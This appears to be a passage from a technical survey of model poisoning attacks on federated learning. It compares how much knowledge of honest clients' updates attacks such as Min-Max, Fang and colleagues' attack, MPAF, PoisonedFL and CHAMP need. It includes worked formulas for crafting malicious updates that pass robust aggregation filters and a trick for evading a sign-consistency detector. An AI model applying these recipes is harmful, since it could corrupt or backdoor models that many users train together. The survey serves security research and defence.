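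Papers disagree about whose updates are used to compute μ and σ. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr write that the attack assumes complete knowledge of the benign clients' gradients. Zhang and colleagues class it as omniscient and define μ and σ as the mean and standard deviation of the benign updates. But Baruch and colleagues present the attack as non-omniscient and say the attacker needs only the data of the clients it has corrupted.

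The algorithm in their paper takes as inputs the parameters that the corrupted clients have computed, the total number of clients and the number of corrupted ones. It uses the two counts to choose z, and it never uses a benign client's update or the server's rule. Likewise, *backdoor_attack.py* in the FedSecurity software library calculates the mean and standard deviation of only the malicious clients' updates.

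Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own experiments also contradict their description. They run the attack for both the updates-only and the agnostic attacker. The agnostic attacker has no benign updates, so it calculates μ and σ from the gradients it does have, and the attack still lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 30 percentage points.

*A Little Is Enough* therefore belongs with Fang and colleagues' partial-knowledge case. It does require collusion, because the corrupted clients have to pool their honest updates and then all send the same result. The abstract of the published version, *A little is enough* (2019), uses the term "colluding workers". Baruch and colleagues report that against Krum, a few corrupted clients are enough for the estimate, and only one has to send the malicious update.

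Baruch and colleagues also assume that the clients' data are iid and that the parameters follow a normal distribution. They say that the attacker must control a "representative portion" of the clients, but not how large this is. If the clients' data differ systematically, the attacker's clients may be a poor sample, which would make the estimates of μ and σ inaccurate.

It is less clear what the attacker knew in the original experiments, in which 12 of 51 clients were malicious in most tests. A reviewer of the conference paper noted that the evaluation didn't specify whether those 12 clients were omniscient (NeurIPS, 2019). If they were, the reviewer wrote, the experiments would not support the claim of a non-omniscient attack. A preprint from February 2019 contains only a hint that they were not. Baruch and colleagues shifted the parameters by at most 1.5 standard deviations, partly to allow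 for errors in estimating μ and σ. An attacker with all the updates would not have needed to estimate them.

The confusion arises because μ + zσ can be calculated from any set of updates. So can Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's Min-Max attack, which looks for the most harmful update whose distance from every known update is at most the largest distance between any two known updates. The formula alone doesn't show which updates the experimenters gave the attacker, so a reader has to check.

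### Ten attacks compared

The table lists what each attack needs to work as originally described. "Pooled malicious updates" are honest updates that the malicious clients compute and share before creating harmful ones. "Local data" means genuine training data on the malicious clients. In all ten attacks, the attacker also receives the global model.

| Attack | Benign updates | Pooled malicious updates | Local data | Aggregation rule | Computation |
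|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on averaging, Blanchard and colleagues (2017) | All | No | No | Yes, including the weights | One weighted subtraction |
| Reversed sum, *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) | All | No | No | No | One sum |
| *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch and colleagues (2019) | None | Yes | Yes | No | A mean and standard deviation per parameter |
| Inner product manipulation, *Fall of Empires* (2019) | All | No | No | Only to choose the scale | One mean |
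| Full-knowledge attack, Fang and colleagues (2019) | All | Yes | Yes | Yes, or a guess | For Krum, repeated runs of the rule |
| Partial-knowledge attack, Fang and colleagues (2019) | None | Yes | Yes | Yes, or a guess | For Krum, repeated runs of the rule |
| Rule-specific attacks, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) | All or none | Yes | Yes | Yes | Search for one scaling factor, usually by running the rule |
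| Min-Max and Min-Sum, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) | All or none | Yes | Yes | No | Search for one scaling factor by measuring distances |
| PoisonedFL, *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) | None | No | No | No | Rescaling a fixed direction each round |
| XFED, Mouri and colleagues (2026) | None | No | One client's own | No | One honest update and a scale estimated from past global models |

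None of the ten attacks uses second derivatives or simulates future rounds of training. The attacks that need the most computation search by trial and error. In Fang and colleagues' attack on Krum, the attacker starts with a large deviation from the global model and runs Krum to see whether it would select the result. If it wouldn't, the attacker halves the deviation and tries again, stopping once the deviation falls below 0.00001. A search that starts at 1 reaches this limit after 17 halvings. If the search fails in the partial-knowledge case, the attacker adds another copy of the harmful model and starts again.

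When Zhang and colleagues timed the attacks on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Fang and colleagues' attack was the slowest and took 97 times as long as normal training. The ratio is high partly because honest clients in that test computed only one gradient per round. If they trained for longer, the attack would take up a smaller share of the round.

### What a current benchmark assumes

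Recent attacks such as PoisonedFL and XFED need much less information than those of 2017 and 2018, but researchers still use the older assumptions for comparison. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark contains eight model poisoning attacks, not counting those that also manipulate data. They define five using benign updates from the current round: *A Little Is Enough*, inner product manipulation, Min-Max, Min-Sum and Mimic. Their version of Fang and colleagues' attack on Krum uses only the malicious clients' models. The other two, random noise and reversing the sign of an honest gradient, need nothing from other clients.

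The benchmark therefore ranks attackers that have very different information. If Min-Max does more damage than Fang and colleagues' attack, that may be because the Min-Max attacker saw the benign updates. Zhang and colleagues obscure this difference by calling an attack omniscient if it relies on information from other clients, even when those clients are all malicious.

The backdoor attacks in the benchmark generally assume less knowledge of other clients, but the attacker may need to know something about the server. Model replacement scales up a backdoored update to cancel the averaging, and the scaling factor depends on the number of participants and the server's learning rate. Clients typically know neither, and the attack's inventors suggest finding a suitable factor by experiment. None of the 15 attacks was designed for fake clients without data, although one such attack, PoisonedFL,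 had appeared the year before.

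## How much does seeing the others' updates strengthen an attack?

Many untargeted attacks build the malicious update in the same way. The attacker estimates what an honest update would look like in the current round and adds a harmful change to it:

malicious update = b + γp

Here b is the mean of the benign updates the attacker knows, p is a harmful direction, and γ is a positive number that sets how far the attacker moves in that direction. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr use this form for all their attacks. *A Little Is Enough* also fits it, with the standard deviation σ as the direction and z in place of γ.

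An attacker who sees every benign update can calculate b exactly and choose from more directions. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr try three: the opposite of b, the reversed sign of each number in b, and the negative of each parameter's standard deviation across clients. They include the third because a filter has to tolerate larger changes in parameters on which honest clients already disagree. Against Multi-Krum, with the AlexNet image classifier and the CIFAR-10 photographs, the standard-deviation direction had an attack impact of 36.8 percentage points, compared with 14.2 for the opposite of b and 16.3 for the reversed signs. An attacker with only one update can't use the standard-deviation direction, because a single update has no spread, so Mouri and colleagues left it out of XFED.

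The attacker also has to choose γ. If γ is too small, the attack does little harm, and if it is too large, the server discards the update. An attacker who knows the server's rule can run it on the benign updates to find the largest γ the server accepts, but one who doesn't know the rule needs a more general test.

### The Min-Max limit

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's Min-Max attack uses the distances between benign updates as that test. The attacker picks the largest γ for which

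maxᵢ ‖b + γp − uᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the benign updates it knows, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The right-hand side is the distance between the two benign updates that are farthest apart.

Suppose four benign clients send (0.7, −0.3), (0.7, 0.3), (1.3, −0.3) and (1.3, 0.3). Their mean is (1, 0), and the largest distance between any two is 0.85. An attacker who wants to limit the increase in the first parameter uses the direction (−1, 0) and can raise γ to 0.49, which gives the update (0.51, 0). This update passes the test even though its first value is lower than any benign client's, because the benign clients' differences in the second parameter add to the distances between them, while the attacker departs from the mean only in the first. If the server averages all five updates, the first parameter rises by 0.90 instead of 1. This does little damage in one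 round, but the attacker can repeat it in every round.

Now suppose the attacker sees only the two honest updates its own clients computed. If they are (0.7, −0.3) and (1.3, 0.3), it gets the same mean and the same largest distance as before, so it sends the same malicious update. If they are (0.7, −0.3) and (0.7, 0.3), it estimates the mean as (0.7, 0) and sends (0.18, 0), which is 1.16 from the farthest honest updates, so the filter may reject it. If they are (1.3, −0.3) and (1.3, 0.3), it sends (0.78, 0), which passes the filter but does less than half the damage. Two updates can therefore be as useful to the attacker as four if they are typical.

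### What the attacker's own clients can tell it

With iid data, the honest updates of the attacker's clients are a random sample of all honest updates. If one parameter has a standard deviation of σ across clients, the mean of m updates typically differs from the true mean by about σ/√m, the standard error. This error is σ with one compromised client, 0.32σ with ten, and 0.22σ with 20. The first few clients help the most, since halving the error takes four times as many.

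The spread is also fairly easy to estimate. If the parameter follows a normal distribution, 20 updates typically give a standard deviation within about 16% of the true one, and ten updates give one within about 24%.

Min-Max uses the largest distance between benign updates as its limit. A small sample of clients will often miss the most extreme ones, but it can still give a close estimate, because a distance adds up differences over all the parameters, and in a large model these tend to even out. If a million parameters varied independently and normally, the distance between two honest updates would differ by less than 0.1% from one typical pair to the next, so the attacker could measure it with two clients. Real parameters vary together, so real distances are less uniform, but the attacker still doesn't need to see every client to get a usable limit.

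Fang and colleagues use the same kind of estimate against the trimmed mean. Their attacker wants to send values just above the largest from any benign client. With partial knowledge it can't see that value, so it draws numbers between three and four standard deviations above its own clients' mean. If the benign values are normally distributed, a number in that range exceeds all 80 of them with a probability of 0.898 to 0.998.

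The attacker can even use its own clients to test an attack in advance. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, it uses their 20 honest updates as stand-ins for the benign ones, adds four malicious updates, and tries each harmful direction against the server's rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that the direction that worked best in this test also worked best in the full federation.

Non-iid data make these estimates less reliable. If the attacker's clients are a random sample, non-iid data only increase σ, and adding clients still reduces the error. But attackers rarely compromise clients at random. Malware may infect only one model of phone, or spread mainly in one country. Suppose half of all clients send updates that average 0.2 for some parameter, and the other half average 0.6. The overall mean is 0.4, but an attacker whose clients all belong to the first half will estimate 0.2, whether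 it has 20 clients or 20,000. It will also underestimate the spread, because it never sees the difference between the two halves. Only updates from the other clients, or information derived from them, can correct this bias.

### Full and partial knowledge in Fang and colleagues' tests

Fang and colleagues tested their attacks with full and partial knowledge against three aggregation rules, using five combinations of model and dataset. In each test, 20 of 100 clients were malicious, the data were moderately non-iid, and the results were averages over 50 trials. The attacker with full knowledge raised the error rate by more than the attacker with partial knowledge in 13 of the 15 comparisons and by the same amount in the other two. The median difference was 4 percentage points.

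Against Krum, full knowledge gave the attacker only a small advantage over partial knowledge. For a neural network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the attack raised the error rate from 11% to 77% with full knowledge and to 75% with partial knowledge. The difference was by far the largest for the trimmed mean with a simpler model, logistic regression, on the same digits. There, the attack raised the error rate from 12% to 52% with full knowledge, but only to 23% with partial knowledge.

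Misjudging which way honest training would move each parameter probably weakened the attack most in that case. The server discards the 20 largest and 20 smallest values of each parameter. If all the malicious values are at the top, the server removes them, but it also removes 20 honest values from the bottom, which raises the average. How far the malicious values lie beyond the honest ones makes no difference, but the attacker does need to know the direction of honest training so that it can push the other way. If honest clients change a parameter by an average of only 0.1σ, the mean of 20 updates will have the wrong sign about a third of the time, and the attack will then push the parameter in the same direction as honest training.

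### The same attacks with and without the benign updates

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr ran a broader comparison on four datasets. Three were iid: CIFAR-10, with 50 clients and two image classifiers (AlexNet and VGG11); MNIST, with 100 clients; and Purchase, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, with 80 clients. The fourth, FEMNIST, was non-iid. Each of its 3,400 clients holds one person's handwriting, and the server picks 60 of them per round. In every case 20% of the clients were malicious and held genuine data. Each result is the average of three runs.

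The table gives the attack impact, in percentage points, of the attacks tailored to each rule. The first number is for an attacker that knows the benign updates, and the second is for one that has only its own clients' honest updates.

| | Krum | Multi-Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 43.6 / 43.1 | 36.8 / 35.3 | 45.8 / 45.0 | 40.9 / 39.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 49.1 / 32.2 | 32.5 / 32.3 | 37.2 / 36.8 | 34.5 / 30.9 |
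| Purchase | 61.3 / 60.8 | 21.4 / 18.2 | 23.4 / 22.2 | 11.0 / 14.1 |
| MNIST | 33.9 / 24.1 | 18.6 / 15.6 | 11.0 / 10.6 | 4.4 / 4.1 |
| FEMNIST | 30.0 / 2.9 | 78.8 / 57.1 | 24.3 / 20.1 | 30.2 / 18.2 |

In 15 of the 20 comparisons, the two numbers are within five points of each other. The five larger gaps all involve Krum or FEMNIST.

Krum adopts a single update. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that an attacker with all the benign updates can fine-tune its own until Krum only just selects it, which an attacker who is guessing cannot do. The other rules in the table combine several updates or take a middle value, so benign clients keep some influence whatever the attacker knows. A wrong guess also weakens the attack more against Krum, because an update that Krum doesn't select has no effect.

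The two Krum results with almost no gap are misleading. AlexNet reached 53.5% accuracy under Krum without an attack, and the two attacks lowered it by 43.6 and 43.1 points, to about 10%, the accuracy of random guessing among ten classes. Extra information couldn't make any difference at that point. The same happened on Purchase, which has 100 classes and where accuracy fell to about 1%. The Multi-Krum and trimmed-mean results for AlexNet are better evidence that seeing the benign updates adds little, since both attacks left the model's accuracy well above 10%.

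When the server picked only 10 of the 50 clients per round, the attack on AlexNet and Krum no longer reached that floor, and its impact was now higher with the benign updates (34.0 points) than without them (15.8). Under Multi-Krum the impact was 22.2 points with them and 14.4 without, and under the trimmed mean it was 14.0 and 9.8. Such a round contains two malicious clients on average, instead of ten. About 8% of rounds contain none, and another 27% contain only one. An attacker that relies only on the selected clients will often have too few updates to estimate a spread. It could do better by also sending the global model to its other clients and having them compute honest updates.

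### Non-iid data and the choice of attack

On FEMNIST, the tailored attack on Krum had an impact of 30.0 points when the attacker could see the benign updates and only 2.9 when it could not. Handwriting differs so much between people that the compromised clients, an average of a dozen per round, do not represent the rest well.

The gap for Multi-Krum on FEMNIST, 78.8 points with the benign updates and 57.1 without, is weaker evidence that seeing them helps. Min-Max, which doesn't use the server's rule, had an impact of 79.5 points there with or without the updates, so an attacker who lacked them could have closed the gap by switching attacks. Switching would have helped much less against Krum. The best attack there without the benign updates was Min-Sum, a stricter variant of Min-Max that limits the sum of the squared distances, and its impact was 8.0 points.

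Seeing the benign updates made the greatest difference against DnC, the rule that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr propose. DnC finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes those that lie farthest along it. On FEMNIST, Min-Sum lowered accuracy by 79.3 points when the attacker knew the benign updates and by 11.7 when it did not. No attack without the benign updates exceeded 12.7 points. The researchers then combined DnC with resampling, a technique meant to make non-iid updates more alike. The attacks became much stronger, and the gap nearly disappeared. Min-Max lowered accuracy by 80.5 points with the benign updates and by 79.1 without them. The dataset and the share of malicious clients were the same, so the value of seeing the updates depended on the defence.

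### When less knowledge scored higher

Some attackers did more damage without the benign updates than with them. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report this in "a few cases", such as Min-Max against Multi-Krum with AlexNet, where the impact was 27.8 points with the updates and 31.7 without them. They attribute this to chance. They trained a new model for every result, with different starting parameters and a different division of the data, and averaged only three runs. They suggest fixing the random seeds or averaging over more runs.

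In their results, Min-Max did better without the benign updates in 12 of 35 comparisons, which covered seven rules and five combinations of model and dataset. The largest reversal was on Purchase with the trimmed mean, from 16.9 points with the updates to 26.8 without them. If chance can produce a difference of 9.9 points, it can also produce gaps of that size in the expected direction, such as the 9.8 points for Krum on MNIST. The gaps of 27.1 and 16.9 points for Krum on FEMNIST and VGG11 are harder to attribute to chance.

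Chance may not fully explain the reversals either. Only five of the 35 comparisons used Bulyan, which selects updates as Multi-Krum does and then trims them, but those five include four of the 12 reversals. Min-Max looks for the largest change that passes its own distance test, which differs from Bulyan's, so knowing that limit more accurately doesn't necessarily help against Bulyan. An attacker who sees fewer updates tends to find a smaller maximum distance and so sends a more cautious update, which a strict filter may be more likely to accept.

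All the impact figures for known and unknown updates here come from Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tables, which their text does not always match. In their introduction, they report impacts of 45.6 and 44.5 points for their attacks on AlexNet without any knowledge of the benign updates. In their table, these are the results against Bulyan with that knowledge, and the results without it are 34.6 and 41.1. The figures they quote for the older attacks, 11.8 and 30.0, are for attackers without the updates, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage of the new attacks. Elsewhere they write that when the attacker knows neither the benign updates nor the aggregation rule, the impact against Krum falls from 39.2 to 27.0 points on MNIST and from 30.0 to 1.9 on FEMNIST. According to the table, it falls from 33.9 to 25.3 on MNIST and from 30.0 to 8.0 on FEMNIST.

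### Three levels of knowledge when clients add noise

Wang and colleagues compare their local, partial and global attackers in systems whose clients add noise to their updates. The local attacker simply trains its clients to increase the model's error. The partial attacker also knows the total number of clients, N, and the number it controls, n. It trains one model honestly, to estimate what a benign client would send, and one harmfully, as its target. It then sends

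(N × target − (N − n) × estimate) / n

In the three-client example, client B made the same calculation when it had to guess the others' updates. With 2 malicious clients out of 20, the attacker sends ten times the target minus nine times the estimate.

Knowing these two numbers was enough to strengthen the attack against plain averaging. Wang and colleagues tested three privacy protocols, each with four combinations of model and dataset, and had the malicious clients add the required noise like everyone else. The partial attacker did more damage than the local one in all 12 cases. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the error rate under one protocol was 22% without an attack, 56% with the local attacker and 90% with the partial one. Random guessing among the ten classes also gives 90%, so seeing the benign updates could not have made this attack more damaging.

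Robust aggregation rules changed the result. With 3 of the 20 clients malicious and Multi-Krum as the rule, the local attacker raised the error rate on Fashion-MNIST from 22% to 31%, while the partial attacker had no effect. The multiplication that makes the partial attacker's update powerful against averaging also makes it an obvious outlier. Under the trimmed mean, the partial attacker was the stronger of the two, with an error rate of 39% compared with 32% for the local attacker.

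The global attacker uses the benign clients' noisy updates to keep the filter from rejecting its own. Against Multi-Krum, it first finds the point with the smallest total distance to the benign updates. It then trains a harmful model, pulling the model back after each step until it is as close to that point as the nearest benign update. Under two of the protocols, this attack raised the error rate above 60% with 15% of clients malicious and to nearly 80% with 20%.

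These results show how much damage an attacker can do if it intercepts every update, but they don't isolate the effect of the interception, because the global attacker also uses a better method than the local one. An attacker without the benign updates could try the same method on simulated ones, since its own software adds the same kind of noise. More information also didn't guarantee a stronger attack. For one larger model on CIFAR-10, the global attacker reduced accuracy to 17.3%, while clients that sent random updates reduced it to 12.7%.

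### When a large share of clients is enough

An attacker that controls more clients has more honest updates of its own, so it should gain less from seeing those of other clients. Wang and Zuccon (2023), in *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods*, observed this when they ran Fang and colleagues' attack in a federation of ten clients that learn to rank search results. Full knowledge helped the attacker when it controlled one or two clients, but helped less when it controlled three or four. Wang and Zuccon conclude that the attacker's own clients then supply enough information.

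But the extra malicious clients also give the attacker more influence over the aggregate, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of the extra information. With ten clients, Krum's guarantee covers three malicious ones but not four. With four (40%), an attacker may succeed with rough estimates simply because the rule no longer protects the model.

Results for backdoor attacks follow a similar pattern. In *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) attacked MDAM, a rule in which clients send running averages of their gradients and the server keeps the group that lies closest together. The attacker starts with a backdoored update and moves it toward the benign mean until it passes a distance test much like Min-Max's. The table shows the backdoor's success rate in per cent, first when the attacker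 knows the benign gradients and then when it doesn't.

| Malicious clients | Fashion-MNIST (iid) | CIFAR-10 (iid) | FEMNIST (non-iid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 / 1 | 14 / 11 | 30 / 29 |
| 10% | 1 / 1 | 67 / 46 | 83 / 44 |
| 20% | 99 / 68 | 81 / 78 | 89 / 74 |
| 30% | 100 / 99 | 92 / 91 | 96 / 87 |

On the two iid datasets, seeing the benign gradients matters only for a narrow range of malicious client percentages. With too few malicious clients the attack fails whatever the attacker knows, and with 30% it succeeds either way. The range depends on the settings. When Yang and colleagues switched off the running average, the attacker without the benign gradients did slightly better on Fashion-MNIST with 20% malicious clients (99% against 95%). On FEMNIST, a nine-point gap between the two attackers remains even at 30%, as expected if the attacker's clients are not fully representative.

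Against some aggregation rules, the attacker has almost nothing to estimate. Yang and colleagues also attacked centred clipping, which shortens any update above a fixed length, much like norm bounding. The attacker only has to keep its update short enough, and it can start from any one honest update. With 20% of clients malicious, the attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66% to 11% when the attacker knew the benign gradients and to 10% when it did not.

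*Find a Scapegoat* (2025) studies a different kind of poisoning, which aims to reveal whether a particular record was in a client's training data. With partial knowledge, the attack lost at most 8.0% of its performance, for both iid and non-iid data.

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* points out that attacks that use genuine clients' updates often assume the attacker has compromised a large fraction of the clients. With iid data, though, the accuracy of an estimate of the mean depends on the number of compromised clients rather than their share. Twenty clients estimate the mean with an error of 0.22σ whether the federation has 100 members or a million, but they have less influence over the result in the larger federation. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tests of AlexNet with Krum, compromising 5% of the 50 clients, which is two or three, was enough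 to reduce the model to random guessing without seeing the benign updates.

When an attacker controls 20 of 100 clients with iid data, seeing the other 80 updates usually changes the result by only a few points, unless the server uses Krum. Seeing them helps much more when the attacker has only one or two clients, or when its clients' data differ from everyone else's. Such an attacker has no other way to learn the mean and spread of the current round's updates, so a result that depends on knowing these is weak evidence of what it could do on its own.

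## How do attacks work without the others' updates?

An attacker that can't see the other clients' updates still receives the global models, knows what its own clients have sent, and can train on its clients' data if those clients are genuine. Some attacks use this information to estimate what the honest clients will send. Others push the model toward a goal chosen in advance and use the global models only to judge how strongly to push.

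### Assuming the next round will resemble the last

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) studied a single malicious client that tries to make the global model label one photograph of a sandal as a sneaker. Ten clients held iid data from Fashion-MNIST, all took part in every round, and the server averaged their updates. The malicious client trains a copy of the model to give the wrong label and multiplies the resulting change by ten to cancel the averaging. In the simplest version, it ignores the other nine clients. In the improved version, it estimates their contribution by subtracting its own from the last change in the global model, and assumes they will contribute the same again. If the client has missed some rounds, it divides the change since its last turn evenly among them.

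The estimate helped when the client started training from where it expected the others to move the model. In round 2, the estimate raised the model's confidence in the wrong label from 0.63 to 0.82. A stealthier version of the attack also trains on correctly labelled data and stays close to the previous honest average. For that version, the estimate raised confidence from 0.17 to 0.47 in round 2 and from 0.34 to 0.89 in round 3. By round 4, both versions reached at least 0.88 even without the estimate, so using it sped up the attack by only a round or two.

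Bhagoji and colleagues also tried subtracting the estimate from the finished update, as client B did in the three-client example. This weakened the attack and disturbed the training of the global model. A likely reason is that the client has to multiply the subtracted estimate, and any error in it, by ten. An accurate subtraction also cancels the honest clients' progress, which an attacker planting a backdoor wants to preserve.

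Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control*, present FMPA, an attack that predicts the next global model from several earlier rounds. It uses double exponential smoothing, a standard method for time series. The attacker keeps a running average of each parameter and a running average of that average, and estimates the trend from the gap between them. With equal weight on old and new values, a parameter that starts at 2.0 and moves to 2.4 and then 2.7 gets a forecast of 2.8. The attacker then retrains the predicted model on its own clients' data until the model does no better than guessing, while keeping it close to the forecast. Zhang, Yao and colleagues report that starting from the forecast gave more stable results than starting from the current global model or from the average of the attacker's own models.

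*Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes an attack that uses the last change in the global model to approximate the centre of the current honest updates. The attacker picks updates near the edge of what a filter around that centre would accept and flips some of their signs. In a test on MNIST with 1,000 clients, a tenth of them selected per round, the attack raised the error rate to 69% under the trimmed mean. The error rate was only 14% under Multi-Krum and 1.7% under FLAME, a defence that discards updates unlike the rest.

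All such estimates become less accurate when the attack succeeds, because the last change in the global model then includes the malicious clients' effect. The attacker can subtract that effect under plain averaging, but under a robust rule it doesn't know how much of its update the server kept. FMPA is meant to predict how the model would change without an attack, but after the first poisoned round it extrapolates from poisoned models.

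### Pulling the model toward a bad one

*MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) considers fake clients that have no data. Cao and Gong first had these clients send the reverse of the last change in the global model, scaled up. Under plain averaging, this reduced the model to random guessing when the fake clients numbered only 1% of the genuine ones, but so did sending random noise. Under the trimmed mean, with 10% fake clients and the Purchase dataset, neither method lowered accuracy by more than 4%.

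Their own attack, MPAF, needs no estimate of the honest updates. The attacker chooses a base model w′ that has the same structure as the global model but useless parameters, such as random numbers. In each round, every fake client sends

λ(w′ − wₜ)

which points from the current global model to the bad one. Cao and Gong set λ to a million. If a parameter currently stands at 2 and the base model has −1, each fake client sends −3 million. The trimmed mean discards such values but, as with Fang and colleagues' attack, the average still shifts in the attacker's direction. The exact scale hardly matters, and any λ of 1 or more did similar damage in their tests.

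MPAF lowered accuracy on Purchase by 32% under the trimmed mean when there were 1,000 genuine clients and 100 fake ones, all taking part in every round. With 250 fake clients, it lowered accuracy by 49%. Cao and Gong also added norm bounding before the trimmed mean and tried a range of thresholds on Fashion-MNIST. The best accuracy under attack was 68%, compared with 85% without an attack.

MPAF does much worse against rules that discard whole updates. In the MNIST tests of *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, MPAF raised the error rate under Multi-Krum from 2.1% to 2.8%.

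### Pushing in the same direction every round

Cao and Gong suspected that reversing the last change fails because the malicious updates push the model in different directions in different rounds and cancel out. To look for this effect in MPAF and in Fang and colleagues' attack, the inventors of PoisonedFL trained on MNIST with the trimmed mean and counted how often the malicious update for a parameter changed sign from one round to the next. Under MPAF, more than 35% of the signs flipped in every round, presumably because a parameter that overshoots its value in the base model gets pushed back. Under Fang and colleagues' attack, about 10% flipped per round during the first 1,000 rounds, when the model's error rate was high. In roughly the last 1,500 rounds, more than 40% flipped per round, and the model recovered.

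Cancellation makes a large difference over a long training run. Moving a parameter one step in the same direction for 6,000 rounds leaves it 6,000 steps away, but typically only about 106 steps away if the direction flips at random in 35% of rounds. The measurements don't prove that flipping caused the recovery, though. Fang and colleagues' attack opposes the direction of honest training, which becomes less stable as a model converges, so the recovery may have caused some of the flipping.

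In PoisonedFL, the attacker draws a random sign for each parameter at the start and keeps it throughout. It doesn't need to know which direction is harmful, since a model moved far enough in almost any random direction loses its accuracy. What it has to work out each round is how far to push each parameter. It uses

malicious update = c · ‖wₜ − wₜ₋₁‖ · (v × s)

where s is the list of fixed signs, v is a list of relative sizes with total length 1, and c is a multiplier. The attacker multiplies v and s parameter by parameter.

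To find v, the attacker estimates how large the honest clients' changes were in the last round. Suppose the global model changed by (0.4, −0.3), a change of length 0.5, and each fake client had sent (0.6, 0.8), an update of length 1. The attacker shrinks its own update to length 0.5, which gives (0.3, 0.4), and subtracts this from the global change to get (0.1, −0.7). It then drops the signs and rescales the result to length 1, so v = (0.14, 0.99). With c = 8 and two positive signs, the next malicious update is (0.57, 3.96). The estimate is crude because the attacker assumes that the fake clients' contribution was as long as the whole global change.

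The attacker adjusts c by checking whether the attack is working. It compares the direction in which each parameter moved over the last 50 rounds with the fixed signs. If the server had filtered out every fake update, about half of the parameters would match by chance. The attacker counts the attack as successful if chance alone would produce that many matches less than 1% of the time. For a model with a million parameters, a match rate of 50.12% is enough. If the test fails, the attacker multiplies c by 0.7, down to a minimum of 0.5.

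The main experiments used 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, and the server selected a tenth of them per round. The table shows error rates in per cent on MNIST, where the data were non-iid and training lasted 6,000 rounds. Fang and colleagues' attack was given every genuine client's update and the aggregation rule, while MPAF and PoisonedFL were given only the global models. FLTrust is a defence in which the server trains on a small clean dataset of its own and gives more weight to client updates that point in the same direction as its own update.

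| | No attack | MPAF | Fang and colleagues | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 2.1 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 75.3 |
| Median | 4.7 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 86.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 88.7 |
| Norm bounding | 2.3 | 31.0 | 5.5 | 90.3 |
| FLTrust | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 88.7 |
| FLAME | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 88.6 |

Across five datasets and eight defences, PoisonedFL did more damage than any of the seven other attacks in 32 of 40 cases. In six others, PoisonedFL and at least one other attack reduced the model to roughly random guessing. Another attack did more damage in the remaining two cases. The larger gap was on Purchase with the trimmed mean, where the model's error rate was 54% under PoisonedFL and 70% under Fang and colleagues' attack.

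The PoisonedFL paper also tests the attack with a fixed factor of 100,000 in place of the adjustable scale. The attack remained about as strong against the median, the trimmed mean and norm bounding, but became much weaker against Multi-Krum. A constant direction is therefore enough against rules that limit each value or each update, but against a rule that discards whole updates, the attacker must also estimate a suitable size for its updates. On the Purchase dataset, about 32% of the malicious updates got past Multi-Krum.

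They also considered using reconstructed data in place of the missing information. The attacker waited 40 rounds and used the global models from those rounds to generate artificial training examples. A model trained on these examples misclassified only 10% of real MNIST digits. The fake clients then used the artificial data to run older attacks, which did little damage. When the server aggregated updates by their median, the global model's error rate under Fang and colleagues' attack was 4.7%, the same as without an attack. The error rate was 8.4% when the attacker had the genuine updates.

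The fake clients' signs stay constant while honest clients' signs change between rounds, so a server that sees individual updates can look for clients whose signs never change. The inventors found that this check detects the fake clients reliably, but that randomly flipping about 8% of the signs in each round evades it and keeps the attack effective.

### Finding out whether the server accepted an update

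PoisonedFL's test for adjusting c is a simple form of feedback. *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) builds a whole attack, CHAMP, around feedback. CHAMP plants a backdoor triggered by a small white square in the corner of an image. After each round, the malicious client judges whether the new global model contains the backdoor.

To do this, the client splits its own data into six parts and trains a reference model on each. It leaves three parts clean. In the other three, it adds the square to 10, 20 or 30% of the images in one class and gives those images the wrong label. The client then trains a classifier to tell from a model's outputs whether it was trained on backdoored data, and applies the classifier to the new global model. The result, v, ranges from 0 (no sign of the backdoor) to 1.

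The client uses v to set the balance between poisoning and camouflage in its next update. It trains to minimise

poisoning loss + α · distance from the previous global model

where α is 1 minus the average of v over the last few rounds. If the server seems to be rejecting the updates, α rises and the client stays closer to the global model. If the backdoor is getting through, α falls and the client poisons more strongly.

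The experiments used ten clients, one of them malicious, with iid data and every client taking part in every round. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary data poisoning attack made the backdoor work 3% of the time against Krum and 1% against Multi-Krum. CHAMP raised these rates to 100% and 83%. Against the median, CHAMP raised the rate only from 18% to 29%, and on Fashion-MNIST it lowered the rate from 24% to 20%. McGaughey and colleagues explain that aggregation rules that treat each parameter separately make it harder to infer the malicious client's effect on the global model.

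The ordinary attack had neither the camouflage nor the feedback, so this comparison doesn't show how much the feedback adds. The reported figures also use whichever of three distance measures worked best against each defence. Against Krum, CHAMP also reached 100% with Huber loss, a measure less sensitive to large differences, but only 2% with cosine similarity. An attacker that doesn't know the rule could therefore choose a measure that works poorly. A client also doesn't need a classifier against Krum, since it can check whether the global model changed by exactly what it sent.

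### Judging a safe distance from past global models

Each client in XFED trains honestly on its own data and then moves its result a distance μ in a harmful direction. The client has only one honest update, so it can't set this distance as Min-Max does. Mouri and colleagues instead base μ on how much the global model has been changing.

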